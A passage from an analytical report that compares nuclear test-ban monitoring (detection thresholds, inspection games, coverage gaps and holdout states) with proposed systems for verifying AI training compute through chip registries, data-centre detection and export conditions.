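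Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories and US negotiator on nuclear testing, thinks the council paid too much attention to known test sites. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a Heritage Foundation discussion (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012), he argues that an evader would avoid the places other countries watch most closely. A large country could test somewhere remote. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the detection threshold at Lop Nor as the threshold for all of China. It applies less to small countries, which have no remote interior.

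Testing away from an existing test site risks detection because workers have to dig new tunnels and install instruments where such activity would stand out in satellite images. The council says that developing a new weapon would require many instruments and several tests, which are hard to hide.

A state that tests anywhere on its own territory is also within range of stations in other countries, which it cannot switch off. Stations abroad detected all of North Korea's declared tests, and an array in Kazakhstan recorded the disputed signals of 2020. A government could remove seismic coverage of its territory only if several neighbours withheld data too.

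Foreign stations are less reliable for proving that an explosion was nuclear, because the radioactive material may stay over the tester's territory for days, as it probably did after Russia's 2019 accident. A large country may therefore control the best evidence of whether an explosion was nuclear, even if it can't hide the explosion itself.

### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) gives seismic events under a test ban as an example of what an inspector might have to sample. In his game, the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to spread them over, and the other side, the "inspectee", can count the inspections as the inspector uses them.

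For example, when an inspector has one inspection to use over three periods, and the inspectee gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught, the general solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the inspector's best strategy. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. If it doesn't inspect then, it inspects in the second period with probability 1/3, and otherwise waits until the third.

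- If the inspectee violates in the first period, it succeeds three times in four, for an average gain of 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.
- If it waits for the second, there is a one-in-four chance that the inspection is already gone and it can cheat safely. Otherwise its average gain is a third. The overall average is again 0.5.
- If it waits for the third, there is an even chance that the inspection is gone. If not, it complies and gains nothing, so the average is still 0.5.

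The inspectee cannot improve its prospects by choosing when to cheat. But a single inspection does not deter it, because it gains on average from cheating in any period.

Announcing the strategy can help the inspector. Without a commitment, an inspector who expected compliance would want to save the inspection, which the inspectee could exploit. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector instead commits to inspecting with the right probability and lets a randomising device decide, the inspectee complies until the inspections run out, then violates. For a single decision in which compliance has a payoff of zero, the required probability is G / (G + L), as in the simple model. *Inspector Leadership* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) also analyses deterrence through games in which the inspector announces a credible strategy in advance.

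The IMS has some advantages over Dresher's inspector, since its stations are meant to run all the time and cannot run out of inspections. But in the theory, the inspector announces only the odds of an inspection, and the inspectee does not learn whether it will be inspected until it has acted. By contrast, the treaty lists where the stations are, and signatories can see which stations are transmitting. A government can therefore look for the place and day with the lowest detection probability, and public coverage deters it only if that probability is above G / (G + L).

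Secrecy about the analysis could restore some of the uncertainty. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers how an inspector should divide limited effort between two states. The inspector should spread the effort over both if each extra unit adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, and concentrate on one state, chosen at random, if each unit adds more. A poorly covered region may fit the second case, because one or two stations are of little use when the rules require three detections. The Secretariat cannot move fixed stations, but analysts in any country could search the data intensively for different areas without announcing which.

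Detection also has to come in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models agreements that achieve their purpose only if the inspector discovers a violation within a critical period. A seismologist might find signs of a weak explosion in archived data years later, but by then any xenon-133 would have decayed.

### The case that the network deters well enough

The strongest argument for the network is that the tests a state could hide most easily would teach it the least. The National Research Council compared how easily a state could hide underground tests with how much it would learn from them, but did not assess any particular network or place.

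| Yield | Prospects of hiding the test | What a state might achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 tonne | Likely to remain undetected | Physics experiments, safety checks, validating some simple designs |
| 1 to 100 tonnes | May be undetectable, depending heavily on location | Further safety checks, developing some low-yield weapons |
| 100 tonnes to 1 kiloton | Likely to be detected unless the state takes steps to hide it | Improved implosion designs, proof tests of compact weapons |
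| 1 to 10 kilotons | Unlikely to succeed | Low-yield weapons that use fusion, including some thermonuclear ones |
| Over 10 kilotons | None | Full testing of new thermonuclear weapons |

The council concluded that Russia and China would probably need several multi-kiloton tests before deploying a new type of strategic weapon outside their past test experience. Other states would need tests of that size to have confidence in a modern thermonuclear weapon. A completed IMS and well-funded American national technical means would probably detect such tests, even if the state tried to hide them, and each additional test would increase the risk of detection.

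National technical means also add a risk that the evader can't calculate. Suppose a government thinks it has a 10% chance of detection by the IMS and a separate 15% chance of exposure by foreign intelligence. Its total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.85), or 23.5%, which is enough to deter it if the loss is four times the gain. Satellite images and informants don't depend on a host's willingness to run a seismometer, so they can reduce the effect of a permanent gap. But a government may be unwilling to publish its evidence, and other countries may not act on evidence they cannot see.

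The council acknowledged that one test might be enough for some purposes. An experienced nuclear state might test once to confirm that it had fixed a fault in a warhead. A new nuclear state might want to check its first implosion design, as the United States did in 1945. Either might accept a risk of detection that would be too high for a series of tests. A state with enough nuclear material could also deploy a simple fission weapon without testing it, so no monitoring network can prevent that.

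Whether this is adequate verification depends on the standard. The council asked whether secret tests could create a threat that the United States would have to answer with its own tests, and found no such case. That standard is reasonable for an American decision about ratification, but it is less reassuring for a country whose neighbour develops a crude or low-yield weapon, since the council accepted that secret tests could contribute to a regional threat.

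### The critics' case

Critics object that the treaty bans tests the network cannot detect. Robinson told the US Senate in 1999 that if the United States kept to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection, "we would be at an intolerable disadvantage". He argues in Robinson and colleagues that rivals could keep checking their weapons with small nuclear experiments while American designers could only inspect theirs.

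The dispute is mostly about hydronuclear tests, which release very little nuclear energy. The United States has used the term for yields below 2 kg of TNT equivalent, and Russia for yields up to 100 kg. The National Research Council agrees with the critics that a state could carry out such a test in a strong container without distant sensors detecting it. Even instruments at the site might not distinguish it from a permitted experiment.

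The two sides disagree about the value of these tests. The council reports that the United States ran 46 of them during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, to resolve safety problems in existing weapons. Leaders of the American weapons laboratories later told the council that they would rather spend the money on computer modelling and other experiments. The Soviet Union ran about 90 and relied on them more. The council therefore accepted that such tests might help Russia maintain or modernise its weapons, but thought they were unlikely to give it new strategic capabilities.

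The critics are right that the IMS barely deters tests this small, but filling its gaps would not help, because even a complete network would not detect such tests. How strong an argument this is against the treaty depends on how much a rival could learn from the tests, and most of the evidence on that is secret.

Another objection, from former Pentagon official Thomas Scheber in the same discussion, is that detecting an event is very different from verifying a violation. The council had concluded that an on-site inspection would probably find evidence of an explosion above 100 tonnes if analysts had located it precisely and nobody obstructed the inspectors. Scheber replies that a state that had tested secretly would probably obstruct them.

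Osugi points out that even under a working treaty, states would make the final judgement about an event. The Secretariat could supply data and analysis but would not declare that a country had tested. An accused government would therefore need only enough doubt to give friendly states a reason not to act. The American accusation over 2020 shows that a weak signal can leave a lot of room for doubt.

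Once the treaty is in force, its members could recommend sanctions, so Scheber is wrong to say that it has no enforcement measures. Inspections cannot begin until the United States and the other eight holdouts ratify, yet he also gives the lack of inspections as a reason not to ratify. His point about proof is still the most serious objection to relying on the present network. More stations would make detection more likely, but they would help much less with the steps between detection and a penalty.

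### What the record since 1996 can show

Floyd counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since. The rate fell from roughly 40 a year to less than one every two years. The network cannot have caused the initial fall, because the five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing before the Preparatory Commission was set up to build it. The network may have helped keep testing rare, but the prospect of political backlash for breaking a moratorium and experienced states' ability to maintain their weapons without tests may also have helped.

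The count also includes only known tests, so how much an empty record proves depends on how likely the network would have been to detect each kind of programme. India, Pakistan and North Korea made no attempt to hide their tests, according to the National Research Council, so these cases show little about how the network would perform against a state that tried to.

| Hypothetical secret programme | Chance that the network would detect none of it |
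|---|---|
| Four tests, each with an independent 90% risk | 0.01% |
| Four tests, each with an independent 20% risk | 41% |
| Four tests at a site with a 20% chance of coverage | 80% |
| Any number of tests too small to detect | 100% |

The lack of any confirmed secret test is thus very strong evidence against a series of large explosions, weak evidence against small tests in a known gap, and no evidence about hydronuclear tests. Soviet history shows how incomplete a list of tests can be. The council cites a 1998 catalogue by Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, of 85 hydronuclear experiments carried out at Semipalatinsk between 1958 and 1989. He did not count them as nuclear tests.

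It is also hard to tell a deterred state from one that never wanted to test. Attempts at concealment would be better evidence of the network's effect, because a state that did not fear detection would have no reason to hide its tests. If China did muffle its explosions, as the United States says, the network failed to stop it from testing, but the risk of detection led it to take that precaution and may have limited the size of the explosions.

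## Uneven coverage and holdout countries in AI compute monitoring

No treaty requires countries to let outsiders check the computing they use for AI, and no international body monitors it. Researchers have proposed several monitoring systems. As recently as September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* described international AI agreements as something that "may become necessary".

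Developers train an AI model by running a calculation on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The size of the calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Most monitoring proposals try to account for the chips because they are physical objects that few companies can make, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Monitoring chips would depend on host states at least as much as the IMS does, and some important hosts might refuse to join.

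### What monitors would check

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide to verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, says governments would need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI systems can do. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design with three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. A model consists of numbers called weights, which change throughout training, so these snapshots work like fingerprints of the training run.
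2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the two sides check that the recorded run would have produced the snapshots, without exposing trade secrets.
3. Countries that make chips track every new one, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The sample can be small. If 10% of a developer's chips took part in a forbidden run, inspectors who check 44 chips have a 99% chance of picking at least one that did (1 − 0.9⁴⁴). If only 1% took part, they need to check 459 for the same chance.

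But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. Unlocated chips limit how small a training run the system could reliably detect, much as missing seismic stations limit how small an explosion the IMS can detect.

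In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. One is checking that declared computing is what its owner claims. The other is checking that nobody has large undeclared clusters of chips or uses declared ones in secret. The table lists the main methods that they and later researchers discuss.

| Method | What it could show | Does it need the host's cooperation? |
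|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, with checks from factory to disposal | Where chips are and who owns them | Yes, except for records held by manufacturers abroad |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip computed | Yes |
| Devices that record network traffic or power use | Whether a data centre's activity matches its declaration | Yes |
| On-site or video inspections | Whether the declared chips are present and untouched | Yes |
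| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Violations that employees know about | Largely |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Yes, from the utility |
| Satellite images and intelligence | Undeclared sites, and sometimes their purpose | No |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. One verification scheme would require monitoring devices in data centres and a jointly verified facility where both sides could test confidential models.

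Much of the difficulty comes from the chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips could withstand a determined government, and estimate that replacing four million chips would cost $120 billion. As a way around this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a whole data centre and the outside world instead of each chip. This method works only for declared data centres, so finding undeclared ones would require other methods.

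### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, finds data centres through news reports, satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The number and size of the cooling fans indicate how much heat the chips produce, and so how much power they use. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

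Small AI computing sites are much harder to find than large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can detect most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, if nobody is hiding them. A site at that threshold uses about 10 megawatts (MW). A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

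The evidence for the 10 MW boundary is limited and comes largely from one image-recognition program. In its test, the program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Even a perfect image of a building does not show what the chips inside are computing. Epoch often cannot tell which company is using a data centre, because rental agreements are secret.

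### Where the chips are

Two datasets show rather different splits of AI computing power between the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counts machines by location, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner.

| Measure | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers by location, weighted by performance | About 75% | About 15% | March 2025 |
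| AI computing power by owner | Over 70%, counting only the five largest companies | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |

The five American companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI calculates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million.

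China's two figures differ partly because the datasets measure different things, and partly because the supercomputer dataset is far from complete. The ownership figure also leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates what Chinese developers can use.

Smaller amounts of AI computing are spread much more widely. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a census of cloud computing providers by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, who found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres). Those 132 regions are in 33 countries, 24 of which could support AI training. The census covers only nine providers, with about 70% of the market, according to the abstract reposted under the Chinese title *人工智能计算主权*. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI chips but leave out at least 31 of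 the countries that host them.

Public knowledge of where AI chips are has improved quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with 44%. Epoch's estimate for 6 November 2026 was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The public could therefore be unable to locate between 22% and 70% of the world's AI computing power.

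The owners of AI chips are easier to trace than the chips' locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to a particular company. They think many of the rest could be traced with further work, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

Monitoring only the best-known AI developers would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Most of the rest does other work, but its owners could in principle use it to train a large model.

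### The largest cluster outside monitoring

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about a fifth of an H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic. Ten thousand chips would then supply 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach the limit in 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 289 days. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days.

| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
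|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

The total share of chips outside monitoring does not reliably show whether anyone could break the limit. If 1% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 200,000 chips, escaped monitoring, they could complete the forbidden run in about two weeks if they were in a single cluster. If they were split among 200 unconnected owners with 1,000 chips each, each owner would need about eight years. Even a system that covered 99.95% of the world's chips could miss a cluster of 10,000, which could complete the run in under ten months.

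Smuggling matters more by this measure than by total computing power. Epoch cites an estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite American export controls, and reasonably concludes that smuggling is unlikely to close the gap with the large American companies. But 100,000 H100s in one cluster could complete the example run in a month. Many of the smuggled chips may have been slower A100s, and Epoch does not report that anyone gathered them in one place.

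The usefulness of satellites also depends on the limit an agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Exceeding the highest limit within a year takes about 80,000 chips, at a site that outsiders would probably notice, while 1,000 chips can exceed the lowest in about a month, in a building that could look like any other.

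All this assumes that a training run happens in one place. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split a run among distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Baker and colleagues likewise count chips under one organisation's control as a single cluster, wherever they are. If runs can be split this way, the owner of 200 small sites could be as great a concern as the owner of one huge site, and much harder to see from above.

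### How monitoring chips differs from monitoring nuclear tests

An underground explosion sends seismic waves across borders, so foreign stations can often detect it without the host's help. A data centre gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, but it sends out no comparable signal that shows a distant observer what it is computing. Harack and colleagues therefore consider observation without a state's cooperation of limited use for checking rules on computing. When China's stations sent no data for at least a year, the array in Kazakhstan could still monitor Lop Nor. If a government cut off the records from a data centre, outsiders might see that the centre was still running but would not know what it was computing.

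A few companies control key steps in chip production, which gives AI compute monitors an advantage that test-ban monitors lack. Many countries have rock suitable for a nuclear test, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Monitors could count new chips at a few factories and follow them to their destinations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, is a closer parallel than the test ban. Shavit cites the agency as a precedent, and Baker and colleagues adapted its framework.

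The target of monitoring is also less stable for AI than for nuclear tests. A one-kiloton explosion in a given rock will produce seismic waves of the same size in 2036 as it does today, so better instruments make it easier to detect. But better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given AI capability. If that amount fell threefold each year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, which 1,000 chips could supply in 322 days. A developer could then train it at a site too small for satellites to find, even if the monitoring were as sensitive as before.

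Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring probably cannot stop a particular capability from eventually spreading. They suggest using it to watch the most advanced systems, so governments have time to prepare defences before others can build the same thing. This aim is more realistic because the largest sites are becoming easier to see. Epoch finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

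Companies can rent chips abroad, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a machine's location does not determine who has access to it. An unmonitored country could therefore let foreign customers avoid the rules, whereas an unbuilt seismic station mainly helps a government that wants to test nearby.

A long training run gives monitors time to act, unlike a nuclear explosion, which is over before anyone can respond. Inspectors could find a 289-day run months after it starts, while it is still under way. If they find it after it ends, they may be too late because, as Shavit points out, the finished model's weights can be copied undetectably and run on ordinary consumer hardware.

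Hosts would also have stronger reasons to withhold data. Russia's air samplers risked revealing a military secret for a few days in 2019, but a data centre's records could expose valuable models, private data or military work at any time. Much of the research therefore concerns methods that would let inspectors check whether a computation broke the rules without learning anything else about it.

### Four possible lessons from the test ban

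#### Plan for a host that stops cooperating

China, Iran and Russia have all had stations that stopped sending data, and other governments could do little about it. The parties to an AI agreement would need to decide in advance how long an interruption they could tolerate, which depends on the size of the data centre. At a site with 10,000 chips, an interruption as long as China's could be enough to complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run. A site with a million chips could complete that run in less than three days, so even the week of lost data a year that the IMS requirements allow would be too long.

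A fixed limit on each interruption would also be easy to evade, because a host could split a run across several short interruptions. The agreement should instead limit total unmonitored computing over, say, a year.

Stored records would make a broken connection less damaging. In Shavit's design, inspectors can retrieve the snapshots later, much as two Russian stations sent their stored measurements in 2019. This helps only if the host lets inspectors back in and cannot alter the records in the meantime.

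If a host did not restore access, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown of the data centre and partial penalties. They also discuss chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. With such chips, a government that expelled the monitors would lose much of its computing power, whereas a host that disconnects an IMS station today loses very little.

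Few governments would let a rival switch off their data centres, and current chips may not be secure enough to enforce the licences. Baker and colleagues suggest that any shutdown could require several parties' approval, or that a host could issue its own licences while monitors watched. The second option would be easier to accept but would leave little power to stop a violation.

#### Start the duty to share data early

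An AI agreement could avoid the CTBT's long wait for ratifications by taking effect among the first states to join. The United States and China together had about 90% of the performance in the supercomputer dataset, so an agreement between them alone would be worthwhile. But it would not be enough, because if other countries' 10% share in the dataset holds worldwide, they host about two million H100-equivalents, enough for 20 clusters of 100,000.

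One reason to start chip registration early is that each year of delay leaves monitors with more chips to search for. They can record a new chip when it leaves the factory, but they have to search for one that a company sold years ago. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states controlled all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began.

Iran has complained that early work by the test-ban Secretariat weakens the incentive to ratify. The same complaint could apply to an AI agreement if countries that had not joined could see its members' data. Members could respond by sharing detailed records only with states that supply their own, which the test-ban Commission cannot do.

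#### Use sources that can fail separately

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had an independent 40% chance of detecting a violation, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would detect it (1 − 0.6⁶).

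Those layers would not be independent if the host withdrew its consent, because it could remove the monitoring devices, refuse interviews and end the official whistleblower programme in one day. That would leave mainly foreign intelligence, and the chance of detection in this example would fall to 40%. The IMS is less vulnerable to one government's decision because it has stations in neighbouring countries.

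Adding layers of monitoring at declared sites also does nothing about undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues note that a rational violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely. If monitors would detect 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 30% at hidden ones, a violator's best option would be a hidden site, even if the first figure rose to 99%. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals emphasise monitoring known chips more than controlling new supplies or finding hidden sites.

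People may be the most useful source of information for finding hidden sites. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. These counts leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. A secret project could use a smaller, carefully chosen team, and AI may reduce the number of engineers needed. But a large project would still have more potential witnesses than anyone could tell from satellite images alone.

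#### Publish what the system is missing

The number of registered chips would be an incomplete measure of coverage, just as the number of certified IMS stations is. An AI monitoring body should also publish an estimate of the total number of chips, the share whose location it has recently checked, and the share of expected records it receives. Most importantly, it should estimate the largest cluster that could be built from the chips it cannot account for.

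An independent party would need to estimate the total, because a registry cannot show what is missing from it. Epoch AI's work shows that this is possible, but with wide margins of error. Its estimates rely partly on sales figures, and its *AI Chip Owners* explains that these can include chips that have reached a server manufacturer but not yet a data centre.

Publishing too much detail could help violators by showing them where the permanent gaps are. The monitoring body could publish global and regional totals and give records for individual sites only to members. This would allow less public scrutiny, as the test ban's published averages do.

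### Countries that refuse to join

The test-ban Commission can offer very little to a state like India that refuses to host stations, and can withhold very little from it. Countries that make AI chips have more influence over countries that want to buy them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which members would normally refuse to send chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. But only three of the eight proposals they compare include export controls on AI chips, and only one would restrict non-members' access to cloud computing.

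Exporters could sell chips on condition that buyers accept checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* discusses video inspections of data centres, comparisons of a buyer's declared use with its normal business, and audits of how much computing cloud providers supply to each customer. These checks could begin without a treaty and would let governments test methods for a later agreement. They are less intrusive than recording what every chip computes, so a country that rejected full monitoring might accept them.

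China is the most important test of this approach because it can increasingly supply its own chips. Epoch reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Supporters of export conditions can reply that Chinese companies still own only a little over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

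The size of a single cluster matters more than a country's share, which weakens that reply. Epoch AI reports that the largest sites exceed 1,000 MW. At 10 MW for every 10,000 H100s, such a site would have about a million H100-equivalents, and Horinger, at 7% of that, would have 70,000. By this rough estimate, Horinger could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 41 days. Export conditions therefore cannot keep China below that limit, even if they keep it well behind the United States.

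The conditions would have more effect on most other countries, which cannot make advanced chips. These countries might still rent computing power from abroad. Five American companies own 71% of AI computing power, so members could close much of this gap by requiring a few large companies to identify their biggest customers. Smaller cloud providers in non-member countries would remain a problem, and a customer could spread its work among several of them. To detect this, providers would have to compare records, which they are likely to resist for commercial reasons.

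Export policy can also change quickly. Official Nvidia exports to China paused after the United States tightened its controls, and by April 2026 the company was preparing to sell China a more advanced chip. Buyers may hesitate to accept permanent inspections in return for supplies that another government could stop at any time. A long-term agreement guaranteeing supplies while the buyer complied would be more attractive, but exporters would find it harder to respond to new security concerns.

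The most serious objection is that export conditions would let the United States check its customers but give those customers no way to check American data centres, which contain most of the world's AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the United States and China would verify each other's compliance. The United States could offer to accept the same inspections at its own sites, which would make the arrangement much easier to defend as arms control. Without that offer, a holdout could reasonably see the conditions as a way to preserve the American lead.
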